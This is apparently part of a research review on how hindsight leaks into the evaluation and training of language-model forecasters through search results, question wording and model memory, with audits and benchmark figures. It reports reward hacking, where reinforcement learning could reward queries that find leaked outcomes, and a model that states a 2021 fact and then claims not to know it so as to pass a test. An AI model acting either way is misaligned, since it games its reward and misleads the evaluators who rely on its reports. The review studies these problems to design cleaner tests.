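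Crane and colleagues have firmer evidence on revised statistics. Governments publish a first figure for economic growth and correct it later. When the researchers asked Claude for the first figure, its answers best matched a weighted average of about two-thirds first figure and one-third revised figure. Claude also made mistakes about when figures came out. For each day over 60 weeks from January 2014, the researchers asked it for the latest month with published figures for each of 13 monthly indicators. On 20.2% of days, most of its answers for at least one indicator named a month whose figures had not yet been published. A test of whether the model can state an outcome correctly would not reveal these errors.

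Even such a slight influence can dominate training. For example, suppose events have a true chance of 60%, and a vague memory moves the model's forecast by only five points, to 65% when the event happened and 55% when it did not. The Brier score improves by 0.0375 in the first case and 0.0575 in the second, an average of about 0.046. That is more than four times the 0.01 gained by learning to forecast 60% instead of 50%, even though the model could truthfully report that it does not remember what happened.

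Examining the model's reasoning catches some of what a recall test misses. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits an explanation into individual claims, finds the earliest date each was public or could be derived from public information, and estimates how much each claim from after the cutoff moved the forecast. But later knowledge may shift a forecast by five points without appearing as a claim in the explanation.

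A recall test can justify removing a question if someone checks the outcome the model recalls. But a model that fails to state the outcome may still be influenced by it when forecasting. The safest dividing line is the model's release date. *Pitfalls* treats this date as a strict upper limit on the model's knowledge, unless the developer later adds information through the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation.

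## How is the evidence of a past date rebuilt?

A model whose training data contains nothing about an outcome can still find it by searching, so researchers who use past questions have to control what the model can read. The easiest method is to let the model search today's web with a date filter, such as Google's "before:" operator, which limits results to pages dated before a chosen day.

### Live search with a date filter

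In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on 393 questions from Metaculus tournaments that resolved from 2021 to 2025. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question. The researchers ran the queries with the filter set to the day the question opened and collected about 100 pages per question from each engine. DuckDuckGo gave usable results for 389 of the questions.

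An OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, then graded every page. It saw the question, its opening date, the true outcome and the text of the page, and gave a leakage score:

- 0 if the page contained nothing from after the opening date, or nothing relevant
- 1 if it contained later information on the topic that did not help answer the question
- 2 if it contained a weak hint
- 3 if it allowed a strong inference or settled part of the question
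- 4 if it gave the answer directly

| Questions with at least one page scoring | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 or more | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or more | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 41.0% | 54.8% |

These shares depend heavily on the grading model. Two people labelled 134 pages by hand, and the model's scores matched theirs on 76%, counting 0 and 1 as the same score. That is reasonable for judging a single page, but a question is counted in the table if any of its 100 or so pages is flagged. If the model wrongly gave a 4 to one clean page in 200, it would flag about 39% of questions that had no leak. A check of 134 pages can't rule out an error rate that low, so the true share of questions with a revealed answer could be well below 41%.

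El Lahib and colleagues also measured how much the leaks helped a forecaster. They had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after its knowledge cutoff. For each question, Google had returned at least one page scoring 4. The model's Brier score was 0.244 with no documents, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 (0.10 in the abstract) with only pages scoring 3 or 4.

The experiment probably overstates the effect on an ordinary set of questions. Every question had a page that appeared to give the answer, and the model read the leaky pages without the 70 or so clean ones that would normally surround them. The grader also had the outcome, so it may have picked out some pages that happened to suggest the right answer. If the improvement of 0.134 applied to 41% of questions and the rest gained nothing, the average improvement would be about 0.055.

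That would still be a serious problem for training. In the earlier example of events with a 60% chance, knowing the outcome raised the reward 24 times as much as better judgement did, so leaked answers to one question in 24 would add as much reward as better judgement on all of them. The leak rate might also rise during training. The model that wrote the audit's queries had no incentive to find leaks, but outcome-based reinforcement learning would reward a model for queries that found them.

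Search results leak more later information for older questions, which are the ones researchers most want to recover. On both engines, more than 46% of the pages returned for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with about 27% for questions from 2025. El Lahib and colleagues think this is because older pages have had more time to pick up later material. Their oldest questions were only about five years old, so the rate could be higher for questions from 2010.

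### How later information gets past the filter

The most obvious explanation is that people edit web pages after publishing them. One question in the audit, opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database that passed the date filter because it first appeared in 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches through 2023.

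An article can also leak later information even if its text has not changed. For the same question, Google returned a 2016 news story whose page showed current headlines in a list of related articles, including one about a launch in December 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* lists comments and advertisements as other sources of such leaks.

Some pages have the wrong date. For a November 2021 question about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, the search returned a page that listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned Finland joining in 2023. A researcher who double-checked the search engine by reading the date on the page would have accepted the page.

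A page can also reveal an answer by not mentioning an event. El Lahib and colleagues found a CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran from 1951 to 2025. Because it listed no war, a reader could infer the answer to a question about whether the two countries would be at war by 2024. Such pages could score at most 3 on the grading scale.

One repair is to have another model read each result and discard those that mention later events. *Pitfalls* points out that this can make the forecaster's score look better than it should, even when no later information reaches it. Before it was updated, a discarded page may have contained evidence for the wrong outcome. A forecaster on the question date would have read that evidence and perhaps been misled by it, but the replayed forecaster never sees it.

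### Rankings made with hindsight

A search engine also ranks pages using today's algorithms and today's knowledge of what matters. *Pitfalls* shows this with a search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020. The top results concerned American politics. One had a wrong date, but another explained how the Electoral College works, which has little to do with 6 January unless one knows about the attack on the US Capitol on that day in 2021. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 prominently displayed the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic.

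In cases like the Electoral College article, every word may predate the question, but the selection of articles still leaks information because it reflects knowledge of the outcome. For example, a model asked in 2018 to estimate the chance of a major epidemic starting in Wuhan would get a useful hint from an unusual number of search results about virology.

A filter that checks pages one at a time cannot catch ranking bias. *Pitfalls* suggests ranking pages by a simple count of matching words, or with language technology from before the question date, and accepts that either may find worse evidence. Its examples of this bias are less conclusive than the leaks in page text, because nobody can rerun Google as it was in 2018 to compare results. How much ranking bias improves forecasts is unknown.

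### Building a frozen corpus

The alternative is to stop searching the live web and build a frozen corpus. *Forecast-Dojo*, the training environment that replays Polymarket questions, documents the process in detail:

1. Capture the pages. The researchers took 15 months of CC-News, a public archive of crawled news sites, covering March 2025 to May 2026. They extracted each article's text and removed pages that were not in English or looked like junk, which left 26.5 million articles.
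2. Date each article. They read the publication and modification times that news sites embed in their pages for search engines, and where a page had neither, they used the time at which the crawler fetched it. In the final corpus, 58.6% of articles have a publication time, 28.3% a modification time and 13.1% a crawl time.
3. Remove duplicates. They kept one copy of each web address, one article per headline within any seven days, and the earliest of any group of nearly identical texts. This removed about 6.9 million articles, and restricting the dates to the chosen months left 18.8 million.
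4. Index the text. An embedding model converted each article into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that articles with similar meanings have similar numbers. The program converts a query in the same way and looks for the closest matches.
5. Filter by date, then rank. The search program first sets aside every article dated after the question date and ranks only what remains. It checks the date again when the model opens an article.
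6. Leave a safety margin. No question date falls within two days of the market's recorded close, because reports on the last day may already give the result and time zones blur the boundary between days.

The program needs to remove later articles before it ranks the results. Otherwise, those articles could take most of the top places, and removing them afterward would leave the model with few results or none. The model could also infer from a nearly empty search that the event later made headlines.

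Dating the articles is the weakest step, because the publication time records when an article first appeared, while the stored text is the version the crawler captured. If an editor added a paragraph in between, the corpus will show that paragraph under the earlier date. Dating every article by its crawl time would fix this, since captured text cannot contain later news, but it would hide some articles for the days between publication and capture.

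*Forecast-Dojo* instead describes an extra check on content. For each event, a language model that has not been told the outcome reads the 15 articles that best match a set of queries and looks for signs of how the event turned out. If it finds any, the researchers drop the event. This should remove the worst cases, but 15 articles are a small sample. A forecasting model may make up to 400 tool calls per forecast and can easily reach articles that the check did not cover.

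Removing duplicates by headline also discards different articles that share a headline, so a daily market report that always has the same title could lose most of its editions.

The embedding model could also bring back ranking bias, because it learned its associations from text available when it was trained. *Forecast-Dojo* uses a model published in June 2025, the month its earliest questions open, which leaves little room for hindsight. But the same model applied to news from 2016 might well connect "jan 6" with the Capitol.

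### Other designs

Most frozen corpora rely on an archive that someone else collected, but FutureSearch collects its own while the questions are still open. Its agents research each question on the live web and store everything they find, typically 10,000 to 20,000 pages per question. The first set had about 150 questions and 1.5 million pages, and the second has 1,500 questions and about 15 million pages. Forecasting agents later search these pages without internet access.

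Saving pages before the outcome gives the most reliable dates, since nobody can edit the stored copies. The search ranking can still leak later information. According to El Lahib and colleagues, FutureSearch's published system ordered its results with a live Google search and then kept only the pages in its store. The bigger limitation is that pages can be captured only from the present onward, so FutureSearch cannot use the method to recover a stock of old questions from, say, 2015.

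Hindcast, Ye and colleagues' system for replaying prediction markets, takes its evidence from monthly snapshots of Reddit from January 2024 to January 2026. The archive holds about 221,000 posts and 18.1 million comments from 20 forums. Each post and comment has an exact creation time, and the database returns only those created before the question date, whether the model searches or follows a link. If a user later edits or deletes a post, the snapshot does not change.

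Ye and colleagues dropped posts and comments with a score below 5 and posts with fewer than three comments. This filtering may still leak a little later information, because readers vote and comment after a post appears. A post that predicted the outcome correctly might have gained votes once people saw that it was right. The effect is probably slight if most readers vote soon after a post appears.

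Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, kept live search and added defences to it. The system has four layers:

- The Brave search engine limits results to pages dated before the question date.
- A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads each result and drops it if the content appears to be later.
- Tools that fetch statistics and prices return no observations from after the question date.
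- The system blocks websites that might display the outcome, such as the page of the prediction market itself.

Murphy then had a different model, Grok 4.1 Fast, recheck 2,272 search results. It flagged 341 of them (15%) as containing later information, even though Brave's filter was on. Gemini had caught 320 of those, and the other 21 were among the roughly 1,375 results that the forecaster saw. That is only 1.5% of the results it saw, but they were spread over 14 of the 76 questions that used web search, or 18%.

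Most of the flagged pages probably did not reveal the answer. If they all had, leaks would have affected far more than one question in 24, the rate at which they start to outweigh better judgement. Some flags were mistakes. Grok flagged one page about Ethiopia only because it linked to a report with a later date in its title. Murphy notes that no human verified the verdicts. The questions were also recent, with a forecast date of 26 October 2025. Murphy's comparisons date from April 2026, so websites had only about six months to change. The same defences would face more leaks on questions from 2018.

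| Design | Evidence | What sets the date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch | 10,000 to 20,000 web pages per question | Time of capture | Only covers questions prepared in advance |
| *Forecast-Dojo* | 18.8 million news articles | Stated publication or modification time, otherwise crawl time | Edits made after the stated date |
| Hindcast (Ye and colleagues) | 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments | Exact time of posting | Much opinion and rumour |
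| Murphy | Live web search | Search engine's date, then a model's reading of the page | Some leaks survive, and many clean pages are lost |

The most direct way to check such a system is to compare replayed forecasts with real ones. *FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for forecasts about companies and share prices. It runs the same systems on resolved questions from after each model's knowledge cutoff and on questions that were still open. The models' training data should not contain the outcomes in either case, so a better score on the resolved questions would suggest leakage through retrieval. The paper compares unrestricted search, search limited by timestamps and archived versions, and the same limited search with a language model that rejects any doubtful page. Replayed scores came closer to live scores as the controls got stricter. The comparison is imperfect because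 the two sets of questions cover different months, and one set may have been harder.

### Figures that changed after publication

Statistics require more care than articles because the institutions that publish them often revise them later. A data vintage is a series as it stood on a particular day. Suppose a government reports on 30 July that the economy grew by 2.0% in the second quarter, then raises the figure to 3.0% a year later. A forecaster on 10 August saw 2.0%. If a model downloads the series today and the program removes all entries dated after 10 August, the model still gets the 3.0% figure, which had not been published by then.

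Murphy acknowledges that the third layer of defence has this limit. It restricts the dates of the observations but cannot guarantee their vintage, meaning the version of the data available at the time. Delays in publication cause a related error. The government publishes June's unemployment rate in July, so a program that filters by the month described would give a forecaster on 30 June a figure that did not yet exist.

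The remedy is to store two dates with every value: the period it describes and the day it became public. For each period, the program returns the latest version published by the question date. Such records exist for at least some major statistics. Qian and colleagues, for example, used first-published values when they tested what models know about the US economy.

Revisions can also cause a question's outcome to be recorded incorrectly. Suppose a question asked whether the first official estimate of second-quarter growth would exceed 2.5%. It did not, but a researcher who looks up the series today finds the revised figure of 3.0% and records yes. Training on that answer would reward the wrong forecasts.

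Company accounts have the same problem. *Pitfalls* gives the example of Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal. In 2002, its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001 changed drastically, and many databases no longer hold the original numbers. A model answering a question set in early 2001 with a current database would retrieve the corrected accounts, which reveal the fraud.

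Wikipedia is easier to handle because it keeps every past version of a page. Murphy's system fetches the version that was current on the question date. This gives researchers reliably dated general background, but not detailed news.

### What a frozen corpus leaves out

A replayed forecaster has less to read than a real one had, partly because of the safeguards against leaks. In Murphy's audit, the model that removed leaks also removed 577 of the results that a second model considered clean, or 30% of them. *Forecast-Dojo* kept an event only if the archive held enough evidence for an informed forecast and showed no sign of the outcome. Those two conditions removed 439 of 1,777 candidate training events and 148 of 378 candidate evaluation events.

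The evidence that remains still helps models forecast. *Forecast-Dojo* compared 12 models with and without its research tools, on questions from after the models' cutoffs or release dates. It used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2, on which giving every possible outcome equal probability scored 0.771. All 12 models did better with the tools. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved from 0.650 to 0.554, while market prices scored 0.498. Some of the remaining gap between the model and the market may come from information that traders had but the archive lacks.

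The models also improved as the question date moved closer to the outcome, but only when they could search. The gains were largest in the periods with the most new evidence, at about 0.07 per step, compared with less than 0.01 in the quietest periods. This pattern would be expected if the models were learning from the news of the time, but leaks that became more common near the outcome could produce a similar one.

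A narrow source can mislead a model as well as leave gaps. In Hindcast, access to Reddit improved the Brier scores of eight of nine models, with Qwen3-32B going from 0.234 to 0.179. The benefit came mainly from questions about sports, awards and commodity prices, which people discuss in concrete detail beforehand. Reddit made the models less accurate on entertainment questions, most of which asked whether a song would top the Billboard chart. Most songs never do, and models usually predicted this until they had access to Reddit and treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence that a song would reach number one. Hindcast also selected questions with strong coverage, using a test that had access to the outcome, so the average benefit on unselected questions is probably smaller.

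Publishers can limit what an archive contains. A crawler cannot store a newspaper that blocks it, and it may capture only the opening lines of a paywalled article. If the most careful reporting is blocked or paywalled, a corpus built from public crawls will contain many reports of an event but few of the investigations that would have changed a forecast.

Missing evidence does less harm in training than leaked evidence. The scoring rule still rewards an honest probability given what the model could read, and when there is little evidence, the right forecast is close to the base rate. A model trained this way may underuse richer evidence later, but it will not have learned to look for leaked outcomes.

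The age of the archives is a harder limit. CC-News begins in 2016, Hindcast's snapshots begin in 2024, and FutureSearch's first set dates from 2025. One set of generated questions reaches back to 1950, but no web crawl covers its early decades, so researchers would have to use digitised newspapers and books. Nobody can edit a printed newspaper after it goes on sale, which is an advantage, but scanning errors and uneven coverage would make the evidence even thinner.

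### The model that does the searching

A clean corpus does not remove what a model has already learned in training. Hindcast's frozen archive acts on retrieval, although Ye and colleagues present Hindcast as closing both channels, retrieval and the weights. They describe retraining models without later text as a complementary approach that acts on the weights. The builders of these systems avoid the problem by choosing models that predate the questions. Murphy used models with stated cutoffs of January and August 2025 for questions from October and November. *Forecast-Dojo* trained a model released in July 2025 only on events from August onward. Its archive makes questions about those events more realistic, but it does not make older questions usable.

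A model's memory of later events can affect retrieval even when the corpus contains only articles from before the cutoff, because the model writes the search queries. A model trained on text about the Capitol attack may search the news of 2020 for "6 January" and "Electoral College" when no forecaster at the time would have thought to. Every article it finds will have a correct date, but its queries will depend on what happened later.

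## How can a question give away its own answer?

A model may be able to work out the answer from the question itself, even if it knows nothing about the outcome and reads only documents from before the question date. This can happen because researchers choose old questions, and often write them, after they know the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* calls this logical leakage and gives the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller can already grade the reply, the answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet know that it was no.

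### Questions that settled early

Suppose forecasters wrote 1,000 questions in January 2024 of the form "Will X happen before 2040?" Each event has a 50% chance of happening by then, with the same risk every year. By January 2026, about 83 of the events would have happened. The other 917 questions would still be open, because nobody can resolve them as no until 2040. A researcher who downloads the resolved questions in January 2026 gets 83 questions, all answered yes. The best forecast in 2024 was 50%, which gets a Brier score of 0.25 on each of them, while a model that always answers 100% gets a perfect 0.

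A few such questions resolve early as no because the event becomes impossible. *Pitfalls* gives the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so the question had already resolved by 2025. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so anyone told in 2025 that the question had resolved could deduce that the answer was no.

A forecaster can make this deduction only if it knows when the test is taking place, but a model in training doesn't need to know this. Outcome-based reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, so the model could learn that questions with distant deadlines tend to resolve yes, then apply that pattern to questions that are still open.

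The same bias distorts assessments of human forecasters. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) shows this with a simulation of 100,000 events and a perfect forecaster who knew the exact chance of each one happening by its deadline. When Lehmann scored the forecasts partway through the simulated period, using only questions whose outcomes were already known, the perfect forecasts looked too low. The error disappeared once every deadline had passed.

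Lehmann examined 2,018 resolved questions from Metaculus, collected in August 2024. Only 35 had scheduled resolution dates still in the future. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they had already done in 2021. For the same forecasts, including these 35 questions raised the frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points. Lehmann warns that people or models who train on such feedback may forecast worse.

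*Pitfalls* reports the problem in two datasets built to test language models. In a 2024 dataset from Halawi and colleagues, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early. In a 2025 dataset from Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024. Even these small shares can matter, because good forecasting improves scores only slightly. If a model improves its Brier score by 0.25 on 3.8% of questions, its average improves by 0.0095, which is about what it would gain by learning to forecast 60% instead of 50% on every event with a 60% chance. There is no proof that the tested models exploited this, and *Pitfalls* accepts that the problem may not have changed their ranking.

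*Pitfalls* proposes keeping a question only if every possible resolution can be checked at the time of evaluation. If a question has a deadline, the deadline must have passed, even if the outcome is already known. A researcher applying the rule in January 2026 would discard all 83 questions in the example.

The rule is another reason for researchers to want older questions. In January 2026, a question written in January 2024 was usable only if its deadline was at most two years after it was written. A question written in 2010 about the following decade is usable now, whichever way it turned out. The question about the Queen became usable in April 2026.

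### Questions written from later news

The people who wrote those questions did not know the answers. When a language model writes questions from news reports of the outcome, the answers are in its input and can influence which topics and details it includes.

A question can give away its answer by including details taken from reports of the event. *Pitfalls* quotes two such questions from a dataset by Dai and colleagues. One is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, and the other is whether a recall of apple juice will expand to 133,500 cases. Both answers are yes, but nobody would have thought to ask either question in advance, and a sensible forecaster would have put both probabilities close to zero. *Pitfalls* estimates that over 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way, while acknowledging that the judgement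 is subjective.

The choice of topics is also biased. Newspapers report that schools in Nevada closed, but rarely that schools in Washington stayed open. If a company shuts down in early 2025, journalists soon stop writing about it, so a question generator is unlikely to produce a question about its third-quarter revenue. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have asked that question, and the answer would have been zero.

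A model trained on such questions could learn to expect that whatever it is asked about will happen. Suppose 90% of its training questions resolve yes, and it learns to answer 90% by default. If only 30% of the questions people ask in real life resolve yes, its Brier score on them will be 0.57, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

The 30% figure is realistic. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language models with web access write 1,499 questions in September and October 2025, before the outcomes were known. When they resolved the questions in January 2026, 29.1% came out yes and 70.6% no, close to the usual split on Metaculus.

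Bosse and colleagues also started most of their questions from news articles, so news itself does not cause the bias. Their articles came out before the events in question, while Dai and colleagues' articles reported the events. A question written from a report of the outcome comes with its answer, but a question written from an earlier article requires finding out what happened afterwards. Bosse and colleagues automated this step too, and an expert who checked 100 of the results found four errors.

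A partial fix is to add a slightly altered copy of each question that resolves the opposite way. This stops a model from scoring well by always answering yes, but *Pitfalls* still found the resulting questions too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand.

To measure how much the wording alone reveals, *Pitfalls* trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer questions without any documents, then tested it on questions later than those in its training data. On Dai and colleagues' four-option questions, it chose correctly up to 80% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. When *Pitfalls* rebuilt the dataset with a newer model and better instructions, accuracy fell to 55%. On yes-or-no questions written by people, where guessing would give 50%, DeBERTa reached 55% for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold.

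*Pitfalls* attributes these results to easy shortcuts. That explanation is convincing for the 80% result, but less so for the results on questions written by people. A model could score a few points above chance by learning from earlier questions that politicians rarely resign, which is a legitimate base rate rather than a shortcut.

### How OpenForesight filters its questions

Chandak and colleagues also generated the OpenForesight training questions from reports of the outcome, but they asked for short answers such as names and places. A model can't answer these by always saying yes. They then put the questions through several filters:

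| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 writes three questions from each article | 744,963 |
| Llama 4 Maverick rejects questions that the article does not clearly settle | 295,274 |
| Llama keeps the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Llama rewrites or rejects questions that reveal the answer, and a program discards any that still contain it | 150,500 |
| The researchers remove questions with numerical answers | 62,279 |
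| The researchers remove questions that resolved before 2024 | 52,183 |

Each question comes with a background paragraph and resolution criteria, which state how to judge the answer and what form it should take. DeepSeek was told repeatedly not to reveal the answer in either, but more than 40% of the questions that reached the fourth step contained it word for word. Llama removed about 90% of these cases by rewriting or rejecting questions. It replaced revealing details with generic ones, such as "Jane Doe" as an example of a full name. The program then discarded any question that still contained the exact wording of the answer. The fourth step removed only 6,760 questions, so rewriting saved most of the faulty ones.

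Searching for an answer's exact wording won't find a description that points to it. One validation question that Chandak and colleagues used to monitor training asks who will give Harvard one week to produce records about its exchange visitor programme. The answer is Marco Rubio, then US Secretary of State. The question's background doesn't name him, but it mentions that the Secretary of State periodically issues such directives to universities.

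Before training, Qwen3-8B named Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security Secretary, with about 95% confidence, because the retrieved articles described her giving Harvard a 72-hour deadline. After 800 training steps, it named Rubio with 70% confidence, with the explanation that the background pointed to the Secretary of State. Chandak and colleagues present this as an example of improvement. But a forecaster at the time would not have known which official would act, so the change may equally show the model learning to look for clues in the question, though one example can't show how common that is.

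The title can also reveal information about the outcome, and Llama's instructions were to leave titles unchanged. Another validation question, about who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025, reveals that Ukraine will have a new prime minister, which was uncertain a few months earlier. A model trained on such questions practises predicting who will get the job, but not whether the incumbent will be replaced.

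A question can also leak its answer when the article it comes from reports an event late. The pipeline uses the article's publication date as the question's resolution date, or an earlier date if DeepSeek proposes one. When Chandak and colleagues checked their candidate test questions by searching the web, only about 70% of the recorded dates were within a month of the date the search found. The forecasting model can read articles published up to a month before the recorded date, so if the event happened more than a month before the recorded date, those articles may report the outcome. The researchers corrected the test set, but did not correct the training set because of the cost. If the training dates are equally unreliable, up to 30% of the training questions could be affected.

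One question can also reveal the answer to another. *Pitfalls* gives the example of a model that learns who won an election and is then asked who will win the primaries that preceded it. Training in date order prevents this, but the model has then always been trained on events up to shortly before each question, so it learns to make only short-range forecasts. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order, so this leak was probably minor in their data.

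### What leaked answers do to training

Chandak and colleagues tested the value of their filters by training Qwen3-8B with the same settings on three sets of questions:

- 30,000 questions as DeepSeek wrote them, which made the model worse at forecasting
- 30,000 questions with the leaks removed but no other filtering, which made it better
- 10,000 questions that had passed every filter, which produced higher accuracy and a better Brier score with a third of the data and training steps

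The scoring rule helps explain the first result. For questions with short answers, Chandak and colleagues use a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. A model that gives its answer a probability q scores 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance p of being right and the model gives p as its probability, its expected score is p². An answer with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.04 on average, while a correct answer copied from the question with full confidence scores 1. If 40% of the questions contain their answers and the model has a 20% chance of being right on each of the others, copied answers account for about 94% of the available reward. A model that has learned to copy may then pick a name from the background of a question that doesn't contain its answer and state it with far too much confidence.

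Chandak and colleagues suggest such shortcuts only as a possible explanation, but *Curating the Future*, the 2026 conference version of their paper, states without qualification that unfiltered questions make models worse by teaching shortcuts. The comparison between the first two sets supports this, because they differ mainly in whether leaks were removed. It is harder to tell how much each remaining filter helped, because the third set had passed several more checks and also came entirely from one outlet, *Forbes*.

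The researchers measured these effects on only 207 questions. At an accuracy of around 20%, the standard error is nearly three percentage points, although comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because every model answered the same questions.

The experiment shows that a model can get worse when its training questions contain the answers. It cannot show whether answers stored in the weights do the same damage, because it did not vary what the model remembered. Qwen3-8B probably remembered few of the outcomes, since it usually treats events from 2024 as still in the future. A program can search a paragraph for a name and delete it, but this remedy doesn't work on memory because a model's weights contain no readable text.

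## Can a model be told to ignore later events?

The easiest way to deal with a model's memory of later events is to tell the model not to use it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a typical instruction in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* They tell the model that its memory ends on 31 December of a given year and that it may use only knowledge that was public by then. It must not use later facts "even if they seem obvious or intuitive to you now", and must assume it never learned them.

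Telling a model to ignore events after a given date takes almost no effort, and outsiders can do it even with commercial models whose weights they cannot change. If it worked, nearly every resolved question would become usable for training, because a researcher could set the date to 2010 to get a forecaster limited to what was known then, and move the date forward year by year.

### Later facts and their consequences

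Gao and colleagues tested the instruction with three sets of questions:

- 675 questions ask about facts that changed. A model with a simulated cutoff in 2022 should name Joe Biden as US president, even if it knows who came next.
- 303 questions ask for the meaning of a word that is new or has changed its meaning. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock.
- 689 questions depend on a later event that the question doesn't mention. With a cutoff in 2018, a model asked when the Tokyo Olympics will take place should answer 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 had not begun.

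On average across DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o, the instruction worked for 82.5% of the first set, 70.0% of the second and 19.2% of the third. The models could usually leave out a later fact when the question was about that fact, but they rarely left out its consequences.

A forecasting question is harder than either kind. It asks about the outcome directly, but the model has no earlier answer to give instead, and it has to ignore everything it knows about the events that led to the outcome.

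The contrast between the sets may be smaller than these averages suggest. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the same instruction and the same three sets, but for the first and third it kept only questions that all its models answered correctly without the instruction. GPT-4o complied on 65% of the factual questions and 51% of the causal ones, compared with 86% and 14% in Gao and colleagues' test. The results may differ partly because Asai and colleagues offered four options on the causal questions, while Gao and colleagues describe two.

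A model can also pass both tests without being ignorant of later events. On a question with two options, it can recall the later answer, deliberately pick the other one and get full marks. In an example from Asai and colleagues, a model with a simulated memory ending in December 2020 had to answer whether El Salvador had adopted Bitcoin as legal tender. It wrote that the country's legislature had voted for this on 9 June 2021, then wrote that it had no information about events after 2020 and answered no, which the test counts as correct.

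This may explain why models trained to reason did much better on Gao and colleagues' causal questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, compared with 13% to 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. A model that reasons can know about the pandemic and still work out that anyone in 2018 would have said 2020, because the Olympics take place every four years. With a forecasting question, the model rarely has such a clear answer to aim for, because nobody can look up the probability that a well-informed person should have given.

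### Instructions that work better

Asai and colleagues improved compliance by having the model write two short sentences before its answer, one restating the cutoff and one listing relevant facts with their years. On the causal questions, together the sentences raised GPT-4o's success rate from 51% to 66%, Llama-3.3-70B's from 39% to 59% and gpt-oss-120b's from 62% to 70%. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step instead cut its rate to 25%. Asai and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning leads a model to retrieve facts from after the cutoff.

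They also built the Multi-cutoff Historical Event Benchmark (MHEB), which contains 900 events from the 13th century onwards whose dates the model had learned. Each question is whether an event of a given name has ever occurred, with simulated cutoffs ranging from nine years before the event to the year of the event. Llama-3.3-70B, the only model they tested on it, complied 72.0% of the time with the basic instruction and 89.5% of the time when both extra sentences were added.

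The correct answer under every one of these cutoffs is no, so a model that just became more likely to answer no would score higher without suppressing any knowledge. Asai and colleagues warn that their method "cannot guarantee true forgetting".

Obeying the instruction can also make a model's answers useless. In *ExAnte*, a benchmark for answering from a past point in time, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked models for the share prices of seven large technology companies one year after a stated date. They used only prices the model could recall, and counted a prediction as a leak if it came within 3% of the real price. They also measured how far the predictions were, on average, from human analysts' forecasts.

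| Model | Leaks, date only | Leaks, with instruction | Distance from analysts, date only | Distance from analysts, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 7.2% | $72 | $491 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6% | 43.9% | $66 | $84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2% | 5.9% | $78 | $85 |

GPT-4o stopped giving the real price, but its new answers differed from the analysts' forecasts by more than most of these shares were worth at the time, so they couldn't be used as forecasts from 2022. Gemini's recall of the real prices was weaker to begin with, and its predictions stayed reasonable.

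In a second task, Liu and colleagues asked for the exact dates of about 300 unexpected events, such as disasters, so the only correct response was to decline. Despite the instruction, GPT-4o gave the right date for 38% of events when the simulated cutoff was one week before the event, 9.5% at one month and 3.5% at one year. Gemini's rates were 98%, 94% and 72%. On MHEB, the basic instruction also worked worst when the cutoff was close to the event. This matters because many forecasting questions are posed only weeks before they resolve.

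In most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, the most effective prompt was an instruction to check whether the answer used later information and, if so, to answer again. This cut Gemini's rate at one week from 97% to 20%. But when they asked for notable research papers published before a given date, no prompt brought the share of later papers below 38% for any model, and the plain instruction raised GPT-4o's share from 82% to 86%.

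These models were from 2024, but newer ones may not follow such instructions any better. When Qian and colleagues gave GPT-5 a past date, its accuracy on dated facts hardly changed.

### Forecasting from 1 January 2023

None of these tests measures whether a model's probabilities match those of a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing simulated ignorance with true ignorance in nine models, using 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. 201 of the questions resolved before April 2024, the earliest cutoff among the models, so all nine could have learned the outcomes. The other 276 resolved after January 2025, the latest cutoff, so none of the models should have known the outcomes.

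Each model answered every question three times under each of four conditions. It gave a probability either directly or after reasoning step by step, in both cases with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023.

The models did better on the earlier questions, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. When the models answered directly, the remaining gap in Brier score was 0.086 for the three that Li and colleagues class as reasoning models and 0.064 for the other six. Step-by-step reasoning did not help, and the remaining gaps with it were 0.097 and 0.067, respectively.

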